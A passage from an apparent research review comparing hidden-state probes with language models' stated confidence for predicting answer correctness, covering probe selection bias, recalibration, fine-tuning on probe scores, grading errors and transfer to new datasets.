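For the GLM models, the probe with the best ranking is not always the best calibrated. The main results for GLM-4.7-Flash use a mean-pooling probe at layer 28, with an AUROC of 0.768, although a covariance probe at layer 26 reached 0.790. For GLM-4.5-Air, they use an attention probe at layer 18, with an ECE of 0.102, although a linear probe at layer 24 had a slightly lower ECE of 0.097. The differences are small, but a paper that took its AUROC from one probe and its ECE from another would report a pair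 of scores that no single probe achieved.

Calibration can also vary a good deal among probes that look equally good during selection. For each model, Xi and colleagues took the 40 probes whose Brier scores on TriviaQA validation data were within 0.005 of the best, too close to tell apart. They then measured ECE on datasets that the probes had not been trained on. For Qwen3-14B, the results were:

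| Dataset | ECE of the chosen probe | Worst ECE among the 40 | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 0.014 | 0.079 | 0.529 |
| NQ-open | 0.078 | 0.164 | 0.436 |
| SimpleQA | 0.075 | 0.132 | 0.661 |

All 40 probes were far better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, but the size of the gap depended on which probe was chosen. On EntityQuestions, the chosen probe's ECE was 38 times lower than that of stated confidence, while the worst probe's was only about 7 times lower.

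Two other choices, the type of probe and which of a layer's activations it reads, mattered less. In all 12 of Aiersilan's combinations of model and dataset, a small neural network came within 0.01 AUROC of a linear probe. For Qwen3-14B, Xi and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.848 using the hidden state and 0.849 using the output of one component inside each layer.

### Before or after the answer

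*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes two settings for a probe. In the "to-be-generated" setting, the probe reads the hidden state before the model generates the answer. In the "second-last-token" setting, it reads a hidden state after the model has processed the answer.

A probe at the end of the prompt can use only information about the question and how the model has processed it, so if the model then samples ten answers, all ten get the same score. The probe can rank questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly, but right and wrong answers to the same question always tie, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5.

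At the earliest position in the forecasting sweep, a probe gives all ten forecasts on a question the same score, and probes there already had an AUROC of about 0.76. Sarfati and colleagues report that ranking improved at later positions in the reasoning, but the gain must have been small at the best layers, because the probe they chose at the end of the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.756. A score that is identical for every forecast on a question therefore ranked the 3,020 forecasts about as well as one that can vary between them.

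Reading the model's internal state early is faster, and it also captures how the model spreads probability over the possible answers before it commits to one. Sarfati and colleagues measured this spread in a larger forecasting model by making it skip its reasoning and recording the probabilities of its eight most likely answers. When they then let the model reason as usual, it was right on 56% of questions in the third with the least spread and 13% in the third with the most. They also trained a simple classifier on such signals to decide when the model could skip reasoning. This cut the number of generated tokens by 30 to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

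Once the model has written an answer, its next-word probabilities no longer describe the alternatives to that answer. The model can still use information about them, because later positions can draw on earlier ones. But a probe that reads a single later vector can pick up only what the model carried forward to that vector.

A probe that reads after the answer can pick up on features of the answer itself, such as an unlikely name the model happened to sample or a poor fit with the question. This seems to matter more for some tasks than others. In Kumaran's test on Gemma 4 31B, reading just after the answer clearly improved the correctness probe.

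"After the answer" can mean several positions, and the last generated token is often a poor one. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B tended to keep generating text until it reached the length limit. When it was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, its output began with "No", then described both as American, and ended with "So the answer is yes". A probe at the last token would read the state after the answer had changed. Probing at the end of the first sentence instead improved average AUROC, more for Llama than for Mistral, which usually stopped after one sentence.

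*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) uses more precise positions, probing the tokens of the answer itself, such as the name within a longer sentence, and the tokens just before and after them. The procedure can use another model, Mistral 7B, to extract the answer, with up to five attempts. Wang and colleagues object that finding the exact answer requires the correct answer as a reference, which isn't available in practical use. Searching for the correct answer to find the position can also leak the label through the position itself, because the search succeeds mainly when the model is right.

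Xi and colleagues compared seven token positions, from the first token after the reasoning to the confidence number itself. They chose the last token before the answer because it was the only position that was both stable across models, datasets and temperatures and always close to the best. The model has finished reasoning by then, so the probe can give each of ten attempts at the same question a different score.

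### How picking the best probe inflates its score

Suppose a test set has 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and a researcher tests probes at ten sites, each a combination of layer and token. Suppose also that all ten have a true AUROC of 0.75. By Hanley and McNeil's method, each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.034. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the ten will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

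0.75 + 1.54 × 0.034 ≈ 0.80

A researcher who reports only the best site would find a lead of 0.05 over a stated confidence that is just as good.

However, the errors of neighbouring layers are correlated, because each layer adds to the vector it receives, leaving much of the content intact, and all the probes are tested on the same answers. If the sample happens to contain wrong answers that are easy to spot, all the scores rise together, which doesn't affect which site scores highest. If every pair of sites has errors with correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, the best of the ten would score about 0.77 instead of 0.80.

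The forecasting study used the test answers to choose its probe. The standard error of the probe's AUROC is about 0.01 if all 3,020 answers count as independent, and about 0.03 if the ten answers to each question count as one. Choosing the probe this way could therefore have turned a small deficit in AUROC into the reported tie with stated confidence. It is less likely to explain the whole gap in ECE, since the probe was also better calibrated than stated confidence on two other sets of news questions. For the GLM models and the mathematics problems, Sarfati and colleagues chose the probes on separate validation data.

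Aiersilan also reports the best layer for each model and dataset, using test sets of about 80 answers, which give an AUROC of 0.91 a standard error of about 0.03. Every probe scored above 0.90, so a bias of a few hundredths would not undermine the main finding, but it would make it uncertain exactly which layer is best. On one artificial dataset, several late layers scored about 1.000, and Aiersilan calls the choice among them arbitrary.

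Ghosh and colleagues report an extreme case of choosing a layer with very little data. Their probes predicted whether a model's repeated answers would agree. For the smallest model on hard mathematics problems, they had only 16 answers for choosing the layer and 12 for testing. The probe at the chosen layer had an AUROC of 0.708 on the 16 answers and 0.33 on the 12 test answers, and they advise readers to treat the result as noise.

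The standard remedy is to train the probes on one part of the data, choose among them on a second, and test the chosen probe once on a third. Choosing this way still inflates the probe's validation score, but not its test score. Xi and colleagues chose their probes using only TriviaQA validation data. In an earlier version of their paper, they had also used validation data from two of the datasets meant to be new to the probe. Removing those two datasets from the selection left Qwen's probe unchanged and moved Ministral's by one layer.

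A test set can also influence the choice of layer less directly. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) selects the layer with the highest validation AUROC, but only from layers whose results were significant on the test set. This filter probably changes little, but it means the test set wasn't fully held out. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer with cross-validation on the training data.

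When data are scarce, nested cross-validation can also keep the choice of layer separate from the test data. Di Cicco split 444 programming tasks into training and test parts 50 times. Within each training part, five-fold cross-validation chose the layer and the regularisation, and the chosen combination was then scored once on the test part. Cross-validation chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. The average AUROC of 0.881 therefore describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. Its 95% interval of ±0.008 is probably too narrow, because all 50 splits reuse the same tasks. By Hanley and McNeil's method, a single test on 444 tasks would have a standard error of about 0.018.

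Averaging the predictions of probes over a range of layers fixed in advance avoids having to choose a single best layer. It should reduce performance only slightly where probes at those layers perform about equally well. Subhnil and colleagues tried a related approach, giving one probe the hidden states from 2, 3, 5 or 8 adjacent layers. Using three layers instead of two changed AUROC by less than the width of its interval.

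Using ECE to choose the layer, token or form of a probe is risky when there is little validation data. When Xi and colleagues drew ten samples of 500 answers, the ECE of one fixed probe ranged from 0.028 to 0.053, compared with 0.015 on the full set of about 10,000. That much noise could easily hide differences between layers.

Choosing the probe on a validation set removes the inflated score, but the probe still has the advantage of being selected from hundreds. A fair comparison would also try several wordings and scales for stated confidence on the same validation data. This choice could matter, because the three formats correlated only weakly in the Qwen2.5 models.

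### When the code reads the wrong token

A probe can also score well because of a programming error. Ghosh and colleagues meant to record hidden states only while the model read the prompt, but an early version of their code kept recording while the model wrote its answer. A probe trained on those states could have used the answer while appearing to predict from the question alone. They fixed the error and added an automatic test for it.

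They also trained a probe on the embedding of the last prompt token, the vector that enters the first layer. This vector depends only on the token itself, not on the rest of the question, so the probe's AUROC should be close to 0.5. They required it to be between 0.4 and 0.6. If the recording had captured output tokens, this check could have exposed the error, because different answers begin with different words.

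One combination, the 7-billion-parameter base model on hard mathematics problems, failed with an AUROC of 0.634 and was dropped. Something about the last token must have varied between prompts, because if it had been the same in every prompt, all the scores would have tied and the AUROC would have been exactly 0.5. This model received plain text instead of the chat format used for the others, so its prompts may have ended in different tokens.

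As another control in their mathematics test, Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on randomly assigned labels, and these probes scored near 0.5. This control can reveal mistakes in the scoring, but not a recording error like the one above, because seeing the answer wouldn't help a probe trained on random labels.

Subhnil and colleagues describe an error in the other direction. To process several texts at once, their code added filler tokens to the start of the shorter ones, which moved the real tokens to later positions. The code still used the old positions, so the probes read up to 512 tokens too early. Only about 51% of the readings meant for the last step of a solution fell inside it. The researchers did not recompute the results with corrected positions. Reading too early can't reveal later text, so the error more likely weakened the probes than helped them.

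## Giving both signals the same labelled answers

Most of the comparisons so far are between a probe trained on graded answers, often from the same dataset as the test, and the model's unadjusted stated confidence. The probe can therefore do better because it uses better information or only because it was trained on the labels. To separate these explanations, researchers can use the same labels to recalibrate the stated confidence or to train the model to write better confidence numbers.

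### Why the labels lower a probe's ECE

Logistic regression matches the base rate of its training data by construction. During training, the slope of the average penalty with respect to the constant b is

(1 / N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

The slope is zero at the minimum, so the predictions pᵢ have the same average as the labels yᵢ. If 40% of the training answers are right, the probe's predictions on them average exactly 0.40, even if the hidden states contain no information about correctness. A penalty on large weights doesn't change this, as long as it doesn't apply to b. On new answers with a similar base rate, the two averages match approximately.

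Stated confidence gets no such adjustment. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in an overall average but not in ECE, so

ECE ≥ |mean confidence − accuracy|

Sarfati and colleagues sampled forecasts from Eternis-Forecaster 8B at a range of temperatures, which control how random the sampling is. At most temperatures, the model's stated confidence averaged about 50%, while about 37% of its forecasts were right. That difference of 0.13 accounts for nearly all of its expected calibration error (ECE), which was between 0.11 and 0.15.

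How researchers build a test set can add to the probe's advantage. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* uses 1,800 examples in each of three subject areas and trains the probes on 60% of them. It caps right and wrong answers at 65% of the examples each. The training and test sets have the same mix, so each probe is tested at the base rate it learned. The models' stated confidence could not reflect this selection. A model that is right on 90% of a mathematics dataset and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if researchers drop correct answers until 65% of the remaining answers are correct, its ECE rises to 0.25.

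With hidden states from after the answer, the best probes in that study lowered ECE by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on mathematics. They also raised AUROC by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.07, respectively. The AUROC gains are better evidence of extra information than the ECE reductions, because matching the base rate doesn't improve a ranking.

### Recalibrating the stated number

Yang and colleagues compared probes with raw and recalibrated stated confidence, using the same training questions for the probe and the recalibration. They tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on seven datasets of factual questions, mathematics and general exams. They used both signals to predict the model's expected accuracy on a question, estimated from 100 answers. For stated confidence, they prompted the model to reason about its uncertainty and then state the probability that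 it would answer correctly. The probe used the hidden states at the last token of the question, averaged over layers.

The table counts how often the probe did better in 21 comparisons, one for each of three models on each of seven datasets. The comparisons use rank correlation instead of AUROC because AUROC needs binary labels and expected accuracy isn't binary.

| Score | Probe ahead of stated confidence as written | Probe ahead of recalibrated stated confidence |
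|---|---|---|
| ECE | 17 of 21 | 7 of 21 |
| Brier score | 16 of 21 | 12 of 21, with one tie |
| Rank correlation | 14 of 21 | 13 of 21 |

Recalibration with isotonic regression reversed the result on ECE but hardly changed the one on ranking. On TriviaQA, for example, it cut the ECE of Olmo's stated confidence from 0.322 to 0.038, close to the probe's 0.031. The Brier score fell only to 0.184, compared with 0.110 for the probe. Always stating Olmo's average accuracy would have given a Brier score of roughly 0.19, so the recalibrated confidence was well calibrated but gave little information about individual questions.

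The result also depended heavily on the model. Olmo's probe had a better Brier score than recalibrated stated confidence on all seven datasets. The probe for gpt-oss-20b did better on none and tied on one, and the model's stated confidence beat it on five even without recalibration. One likely reason is that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model. It could work towards an answer while considering its confidence, whereas the probe used hidden states from before any reasoning, so the comparison was uneven even though both signals had the same labels. However, the probe took far less compute because it needed no written reply.

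Yang and colleagues also tried putting three examples from the training set in the prompt, which uses labelled data with far fewer resources. In all three models, this slightly improved the Brier score of stated confidence on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and slightly worsened it on TriviaQA.

In the mathematics test by Sarfati and colleagues described earlier, stated confidence had benefited from labels in both the model's training and later recalibration. The probe still ranked answers better, but stated confidence had the lower ECE. The paper reports a difference of 0.040 (95% interval 0.009 to 0.074), but the two ECEs it gives, 0.125 and 0.143, differ by 0.018, so the size of the lead is uncertain. Recalibrated stated confidence could also have a lower ECE than probes on MATH-500, whose problems resemble the probe's training problems.

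For Qwen3-8B without the extra training, the probe did better on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.894 against 0.752 and an ECE of 0.083 against 0.270. The researchers compared the probe with raw and recalibrated token probabilities because they did not ask that model to state its confidence.

Probes can need recalibration too. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that choose between a person's judgement and a model's, partly by comparing how confident each is. On one set of test answers, Platt scaling cut the ECE of a linear probe from 0.141 to 0.072 and that of a small neural network from 0.125 to 0.039. The neural network had the lower ECE after recalibration, but the linear probe had the better Brier score (0.184 against 0.196).

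Shi and colleagues also show that recalibration can make a confidence signal look better calibrated than it is. For signals taken from the outputs of commercial models, one recalibration fitted across all datasets lowered the combined ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, but ECE within individual datasets remained between 0.14 and 0.18. Suppose a model gets 90% of one dataset right and 30% of another of equal size. A constant confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of zero on the combined answers and 0.3 on each dataset. A low combined ECE after recalibration therefore shows mainly that confidence matches accuracy on average across the datasets, which is little help to someone who works with only one kind of question.

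### Combining the stated number with other clues

Recalibration can correct the scale of stated confidence, but it can't separate a right answer from a wrong one when the model gave both the same number. To improve the ranking, researchers have to combine the labels with more information. Xi and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression on four features of a model's output: the stated confidence, the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations and the token probability. On TriviaQA, the regression raised AUROC from 0.825 to 0.858 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.669 to 0.770 for Ministral 3 8B. For Qwen, this closed about a quarter of the gap to the probe's AUROC of 0.948. Some of the probe's lead in the original comparison thus came from using labels to combine several clues, but these four features could not account for most of it.

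### Training the model to judge its answers

Fine-tuning can change the ranking because it changes how the model produces its confidence. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this approach. According to Xi and colleagues, it compares probes with stated confidence in models that don't reason before answering. Kapoor and colleagues found that probes on an unchanged model generalised poorly, so they trained a separate model to predict correctness.

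Shi and colleagues built a similar predictor with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. Their adapted Qwen3.5-9B took in the question, reasoning and answer, and an added output predicted whether the answer was right. They trained it on 348 answers. On new answers, its AUROC within datasets averaged 0.728, against 0.698 for agreement among five sampled answers, but the difference could be due to chance. The predictor needed a fifth of the computation, and its ECE was about half as high (0.093 against 0.181).

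Such a predictor doesn't change the model's stated confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains the stated confidence directly, using a version of the Brier score. The paper criticises earlier methods that gave every question in a category the same target confidence, because questions within a category differ in difficulty. Lin and colleagues had set targets this way for GPT-3's arithmetic problems.

Researchers can also train a model to imitate a target confidence written into each example. Jon-Paul Cacioli's pilot study, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, shows how the choice of examples can make this fail. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each and turned the number of correct answers into a target between 5% and 95%. The preregistered plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on wrong answers.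 Almost all the remaining targets were high, so the model learned to keep stating high confidence, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

In a follow-up that was not preregistered, Cacioli restored the other 893 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. Shuffling the targets among questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain. Probes on the original model had AUROCs between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on layer and token.

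The trained model almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%, but it was right 22.3% of the time when it said 5% and 77.1% of the time when it said 95%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Its accuracy on TriviaQA also fell by 7.5 percentage points, possibly because it had trained on wrong answers.

### Using a probe to set the targets

*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) instead used probe scores as the fine-tuning targets for eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the models' stated confidence averaged about 95 to 99%. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning recovered 91 to 115% of the probe's discrimination. Such percentages depend on the starting point. If they were ratios of raw AUROCs, a signal at chance (0.50) would already count as recovering 62.5% of the discrimination of a probe with an AUROC of 0.80.

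At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version of the training closed 66% of the gap. This result uses the probabilities the model gave to the possible confidence tokens, not the number it printed. Calibration still needed a separate step, Platt scaling, which brought the ECE to 0.042.

Xi and colleagues designed their version for models that reason in writing. They sampled 20 responses to each TriviaQA training question and scored each response with the probe. They then replaced the stated confidence with the probe's score, both after the answer and wherever it appeared in the reasoning. In one response, Qwen wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture and stated a confidence of 85. The probe scored the response 0.665, so they changed the 85 to 66 in the training text.

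Another language model checked that the wording of each response still suited its new number. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of the same model, which had not been trained as a reasoning assistant, on 10,000 of these responses. A variant used the average probe score for all 20 responses to a question.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. "New datasets" gives the average over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA, which played no part in training.

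| Source of confidence | TriviaQA: ECE / AUROC | New datasets: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, as written | 0.178 / 0.825 | 0.542 / 0.715 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | 0.013 / 0.825 | 0.274 / 0.714 |
| Fine-tuned on the share of correct answers | 0.093 / 0.878 | 0.227 / 0.747 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 / 0.913 | 0.125 / 0.815 |
| Fine-tuned on probe scores | 0.024 / 0.928 | 0.113 / 0.783 |
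| Fine-tuned on average probe scores | 0.012 / 0.930 | 0.099 / 0.785 |
| Probe on the original model | 0.015 / 0.948 | 0.056 / 0.814 |

On TriviaQA, recalibration matched the probe on ECE with almost no extra resources. Fine-tuning ranked answers better and did better on new datasets. These gains came from the new confidence targets, since fine-tuning on the same kind of responses with their original confidence left the ECE on new datasets at 0.522.

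ConfTuner ranked answers to the new datasets as well as the probe did, although this result comes from a single training run. Its main flaw was that it sometimes gave inconsistent confidences within a response. About 22% of its responses also stated a confidence during the reasoning, and in 28% of those the final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points. With fine-tuning on probe scores, that share was 0.1%.

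Probe scores made better targets than the measured share of correct answers, even though the measured share was a closer estimate of the model's accuracy on the training questions. To find out why, Xi and colleagues mixed the two kinds of target. Keeping the order of the measured shares but using the probe scores' less extreme values halved the ECE on TriviaQA but did not improve it on the new datasets. Keeping the probe's order but using the measured values lowered the ECE on the new datasets to 0.145. The probe's advantage on new questions therefore came from its ordering.

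Their explanation is that a probe score depends only on the model's hidden state, so the fine-tuned model can learn to reproduce it. Measured accuracy also varies for reasons that the hidden state doesn't reflect, and a model can memorise this variation for the training questions but can't predict it for other questions. In support of this, the fine-tuned models fitted their training targets more closely when the targets followed the probe's ordering.

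### What remains of the gap

Fine-tuning on average probe scores closed about 85% of the AUROC gap between Qwen's stated confidence and the probe on TriviaQA, and about 70% on the new datasets. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, almost none of the gap remained. On MMLU, an exam-style test, the AUROC was 0.729 for the original stated confidence, 0.857 for the probe and 0.856 for the fine-tuned model. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the fine-tuned model had a higher AUROC than the probe (0.848 versus 0.828).

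These percentages are approximate because fine-tuning also changes the answers. Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 72.9% to 74.7%, so the probe and the fine-tuned model were no longer rating the same answers. A small difference in AUROC could come from the difference in answers as well as from the confidence.

The forecasting results fit the same pattern. The developers of Eternis-Forecaster 8B had trained it with reinforcement learning on questions from the collection that Sarfati and colleagues used, and its stated confidence tied with the probe on AUROC. In the two GLM models, which had no such training, the probe's AUROC was about 0.1 higher. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

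Cacioli argues that the gap closed because the original model already had the information and fine-tuning connected it to the stated number. As evidence, Cacioli reports that swapping hidden states at the position where the model writes its confidence had strong effects in both directions, while the same swap in the middle of the question did not. But fine-tuning might instead have taught the model to predict correctness in a new way, from labelled examples, as the probe learned to do. The swaps show where the change takes effect, but they don't establish whether the model had an estimate of its own correctness before fine-tuning.

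On either view, a large gap before fine-tuning is weak evidence that stated confidence is inherently limited, because suitable training can make it nearly as informative as a probe's output. Some wrong answers still receive high confidence from both. When Qwen chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question however the options were ordered, the probe's confidence in that answer averaged 0.67, and the other sources of confidence averaged between 0.65 and 0.89.

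### How many labels a probe needs

Platt scaling fits two numbers, while a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model typically fits about 4,000. Recalibrated stated confidence should therefore do better when there are few labels. Yang and colleagues' results with their smallest training set, 348 questions from the science exam GPQA, give some support for this. Recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe in all three models and a better Brier score in two. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's rank correlation was −0.01, so it had learned nothing useful about which questions the model could answer. But Olmo's probe reached 0.40 with the same number of questions, so the minimum number of labels a probe needs varies between models.

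The number of labels in the smaller class also matters. The three models got only 2 to 4% of SimpleQA questions right, and the probes' rank correlations on that dataset ranged from 0.03 to 0.16. At Qwen's accuracy of 3.1%, a thousand training questions with one answer each would yield about 31 correct answers.

Repeating each question many times is less important. If a model gets a question right with probability μ, the expected training penalty for a single graded answer is

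−μ log p − (1 − μ) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = μ, so one answer per question gives the right target on average, and more answers reduce the noise. Yang and colleagues retrained their probes with 10 graded answers per question instead of 100. The Brier score on TriviaQA went from 0.110 to 0.112 for Olmo, from 0.116 to 0.108 for Qwen and from 0.103 to 0.086 for gpt-oss-20b. On GSM8K, no score changed by more than 0.001.

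Noisier labels are unlikely to have improved the score of gpt-oss-20b's probe. The improvement more likely came from variation between training runs, and it was large enough to bring the probe almost level with recalibrated stated confidence, which scored 0.081.

### How grading errors affect the comparison

Averaging over more answers doesn't help if the grader makes systematic mistakes. Suppose a grader marks a share α of right answers as wrong and a share β of wrong answers as right. A group of answers with true accuracy c then has a graded accuracy of

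(1 − α)c + β(1 − c)

A grader with an incomplete list of accepted answers might reject 10% of right answers and accept no wrong ones. A model that states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time would then appear to be right 81% of the time, giving it an ECE of 0.09. A probe trained on the same grades would learn to predict 81% and appear perfectly calibrated. Recalibrating stated confidence on those grades removes the probe's advantage, but both signals then predict whether the grader will accept an answer rather than whether it is right.

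Random grading errors also pull AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and b the share of answers graded wrong that are actually right. If the errors are unrelated to the confidence score,

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If half the answers are right and 5% of grades are wrong in each direction, a is 0.95 and b is 0.05. True AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 are then measured as 0.86 and 0.77, so a probe's lead shrinks only from 0.10 to 0.09. If only 5% of the answers are right, the same error rate means that half of the answers graded right are actually wrong. The two AUROCs fall to about 0.70 and 0.65, which halves the lead. Hard datasets such as SimpleQA therefore need especially accurate grading.

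Errors that follow a pattern can favour the probe instead, because it can learn to predict them. A model fine-tuned on the probe's scores can learn them too, but recalibrating stated confidence can't capture them because its only input is a single number.

Sarfati and colleagues used a language model to grade both the training and the test forecasts, because matching exact strings would reject variants such as "F.B.I.". Xi and colleagues also used a language model, but checked 700 of its grades by hand. Shi and colleagues required their datasets' reference labels to be at least 90% accurate.

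Fine-tuning can also change the format of a model's answers. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a program could read all 498 of the original model's MMLU answers and 470 of the fine-tuned model's, but only 66 from the control model trained on shuffled confidence targets. The control's reported accuracy of 56.1% and AUROC of 0.523 can therefore describe only a small and possibly unusual part of the test.

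Using one grader for the training answers and another for the test answers would help show how much of a probe's lead depends on the first grader's biases. People would be the best graders for the test answers, since two language models may make the same mistakes.

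## Testing probes on new subjects and datasets

A probe trained on labelled answers can also learn patterns specific to one dataset. If a model gets most geography questions in a trivia collection right and most sports questions wrong, a probe can score well by recognising the subject. This should fail on a collection where the model is better at sport. Stated confidence needs no labelled answers, so it has not learned such patterns unless developers have trained it. Testing both signals on data unlike the probe's training data shows how much of the probe's advantage over stated confidence depends on familiar questions.

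On new data, a probe can either fail to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, or rank them well but assign probabilities that don't match how often the answers are correct.

### When the share of right answers changes

A change in the base rate alone can make a probe poorly calibrated. Suppose a model gets 730 of 1,000 questions right in the training dataset and 70 of 1,000 in a new one. The probe has only two scores, and in both datasets it gives the high score to 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Answers with the high score are then right 89% of the time in the training dataset but only 18% of the time in the new one.

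| | Training dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| High score: right / wrong answers | 657 / 81 | 63 / 279 |
| High score: share right | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Low score: right / wrong answers | 73 / 189 | 7 / 651 |
| Low score: share right | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECE if the scores are 0.89 and 0.28 | 0 | 0.42 |

The AUROC stays the same, but the probe is now badly overconfident. If π is the old base rate and π′ the new one, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

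new odds = probe's odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Here the odds shrink by a factor of about 36, so a score of 0.95 should become 0.35. The correction requires an estimate of the new base rate, usually obtained by grading some of the new answers.

The example assumes that wrong answers to the new questions look just like wrong answers to the old ones. But harder questions may produce hidden states that the probe already associates with errors, and its scores will then fall without any correction. The change was almost the same when the probe that Xi and colleagues trained on TriviaQA was applied to SimpleQA, where 6.6% of answers were right. Its ECE there was 0.075, so its average score was at most 0.075 above the model's accuracy, or about 0.14. If the average had stayed at 0.73, the ECE would have been at least 0.66, so the probe evidently gave lower scores to the harder questions.

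Small choices in training can affect how far the scores adjust. Among the 40 Ministral 3 8B probes that were nearly tied on TriviaQA, the worst had an ECE of 0.217 on SimpleQA, still far below the model's stated confidence at 0.761.

### Ranking that survives without the scale

The same TriviaQA probe's scores moved in the wrong direction on mathematics. Xi and colleagues applied it unchanged to Qwen3-14B's solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and compared it with the model's stated confidence on the 70% of solutions where that confidence was readable. The model got 94.4% of these right. The probe had a higher AUROC than stated confidence (0.864 against 0.638) but a worse ECE (0.398 against 0.045).

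The change in base rate can't explain this. With more right answers than in training, the probe's average score should have risen above 0.73. For its ECE to reach 0.398 at this accuracy, the average must have been below about 0.66, so the probe gave lower scores on mathematics than on trivia, as if mathematics were harder for the model. Stated confidence could easily get a low ECE because nearly all the answers were right. Its Brier score of 0.052 was about what a constant forecast of the base rate would get.

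Xi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the probe's TriviaQA scores, and its stated confidence on MATH-500 did better than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.872 and an ECE of 0.053. The same fine-tuning without the probe's scores gave an AUROC of 0.718. The model's stated confidence kept the probe's ranking information without its error of scale, although high accuracy again makes the low ECE less impressive.

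On news forecasts, Sarfati and colleagues tested the Eternis-Forecaster 8B probe on questions from two new sources:

| Source of questions | Probe's ECE | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

The probe remained better calibrated than stated confidence on both new sources, but by a smaller margin, and its ECE on Al Jazeera was more than three times as high as on the original test. The AUROC of stated confidence also fell on Al Jazeera, from 0.758 to 0.587, which is close to chance. The model, like the probe, had trained on the original collection, so the new sources tested both signals outside their training data. The prompt format changed too, since the Sky Sports prompts and those in one of the two Al Jazeera sets contained no news articles. The probe's reported results on the new sources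 include only ECE, so they don't show whether it ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did.

A change of language tests the same two properties while keeping the questions fixed. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a probe on a model's answers to questions in French and applied it to other languages. Their probe learns a weighted average of all the model's layers. These are some of the results for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, a set of translated search questions, with the probe reading the last token of the answer:

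| Language | Share correct | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, probe trained on that language | ECE, French probe | ECE, probe trained on that language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Spanish | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| English | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Polish | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Kyriakou and colleagues found that ranking generally worsened with linguistic distance from the training language, but calibration followed no such pattern. They suggest that calibration responds more to changes in the base rate. That can't be the only cause, because the model was as accurate in Spanish as in French and the probe trained on French ranked answers equally well in both, yet the probe's ECE rose from 0.12 in French to 0.20 in Spanish. In Spanish, English and Polish, this probe's Brier score was worse than that of a constant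 forecast equal to the model's accuracy in the language.

### From trivia to other facts and to mathematics

The widest comparison with stated confidence on new data uses probes that read the question before the model answers. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used an especially simple probe. They averaged the hidden states at the end of questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, w. A new question's score is

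score = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖

where h is its hidden state and m is the midpoint between the two averages. They learned the direction from TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to questions about birth years, the countries of cities, Olympic medals, simple arithmetic and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They also trained a question-only baseline on TriviaQA, a logistic regression on a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The AUROCs across the six models were:

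| Test questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Question-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

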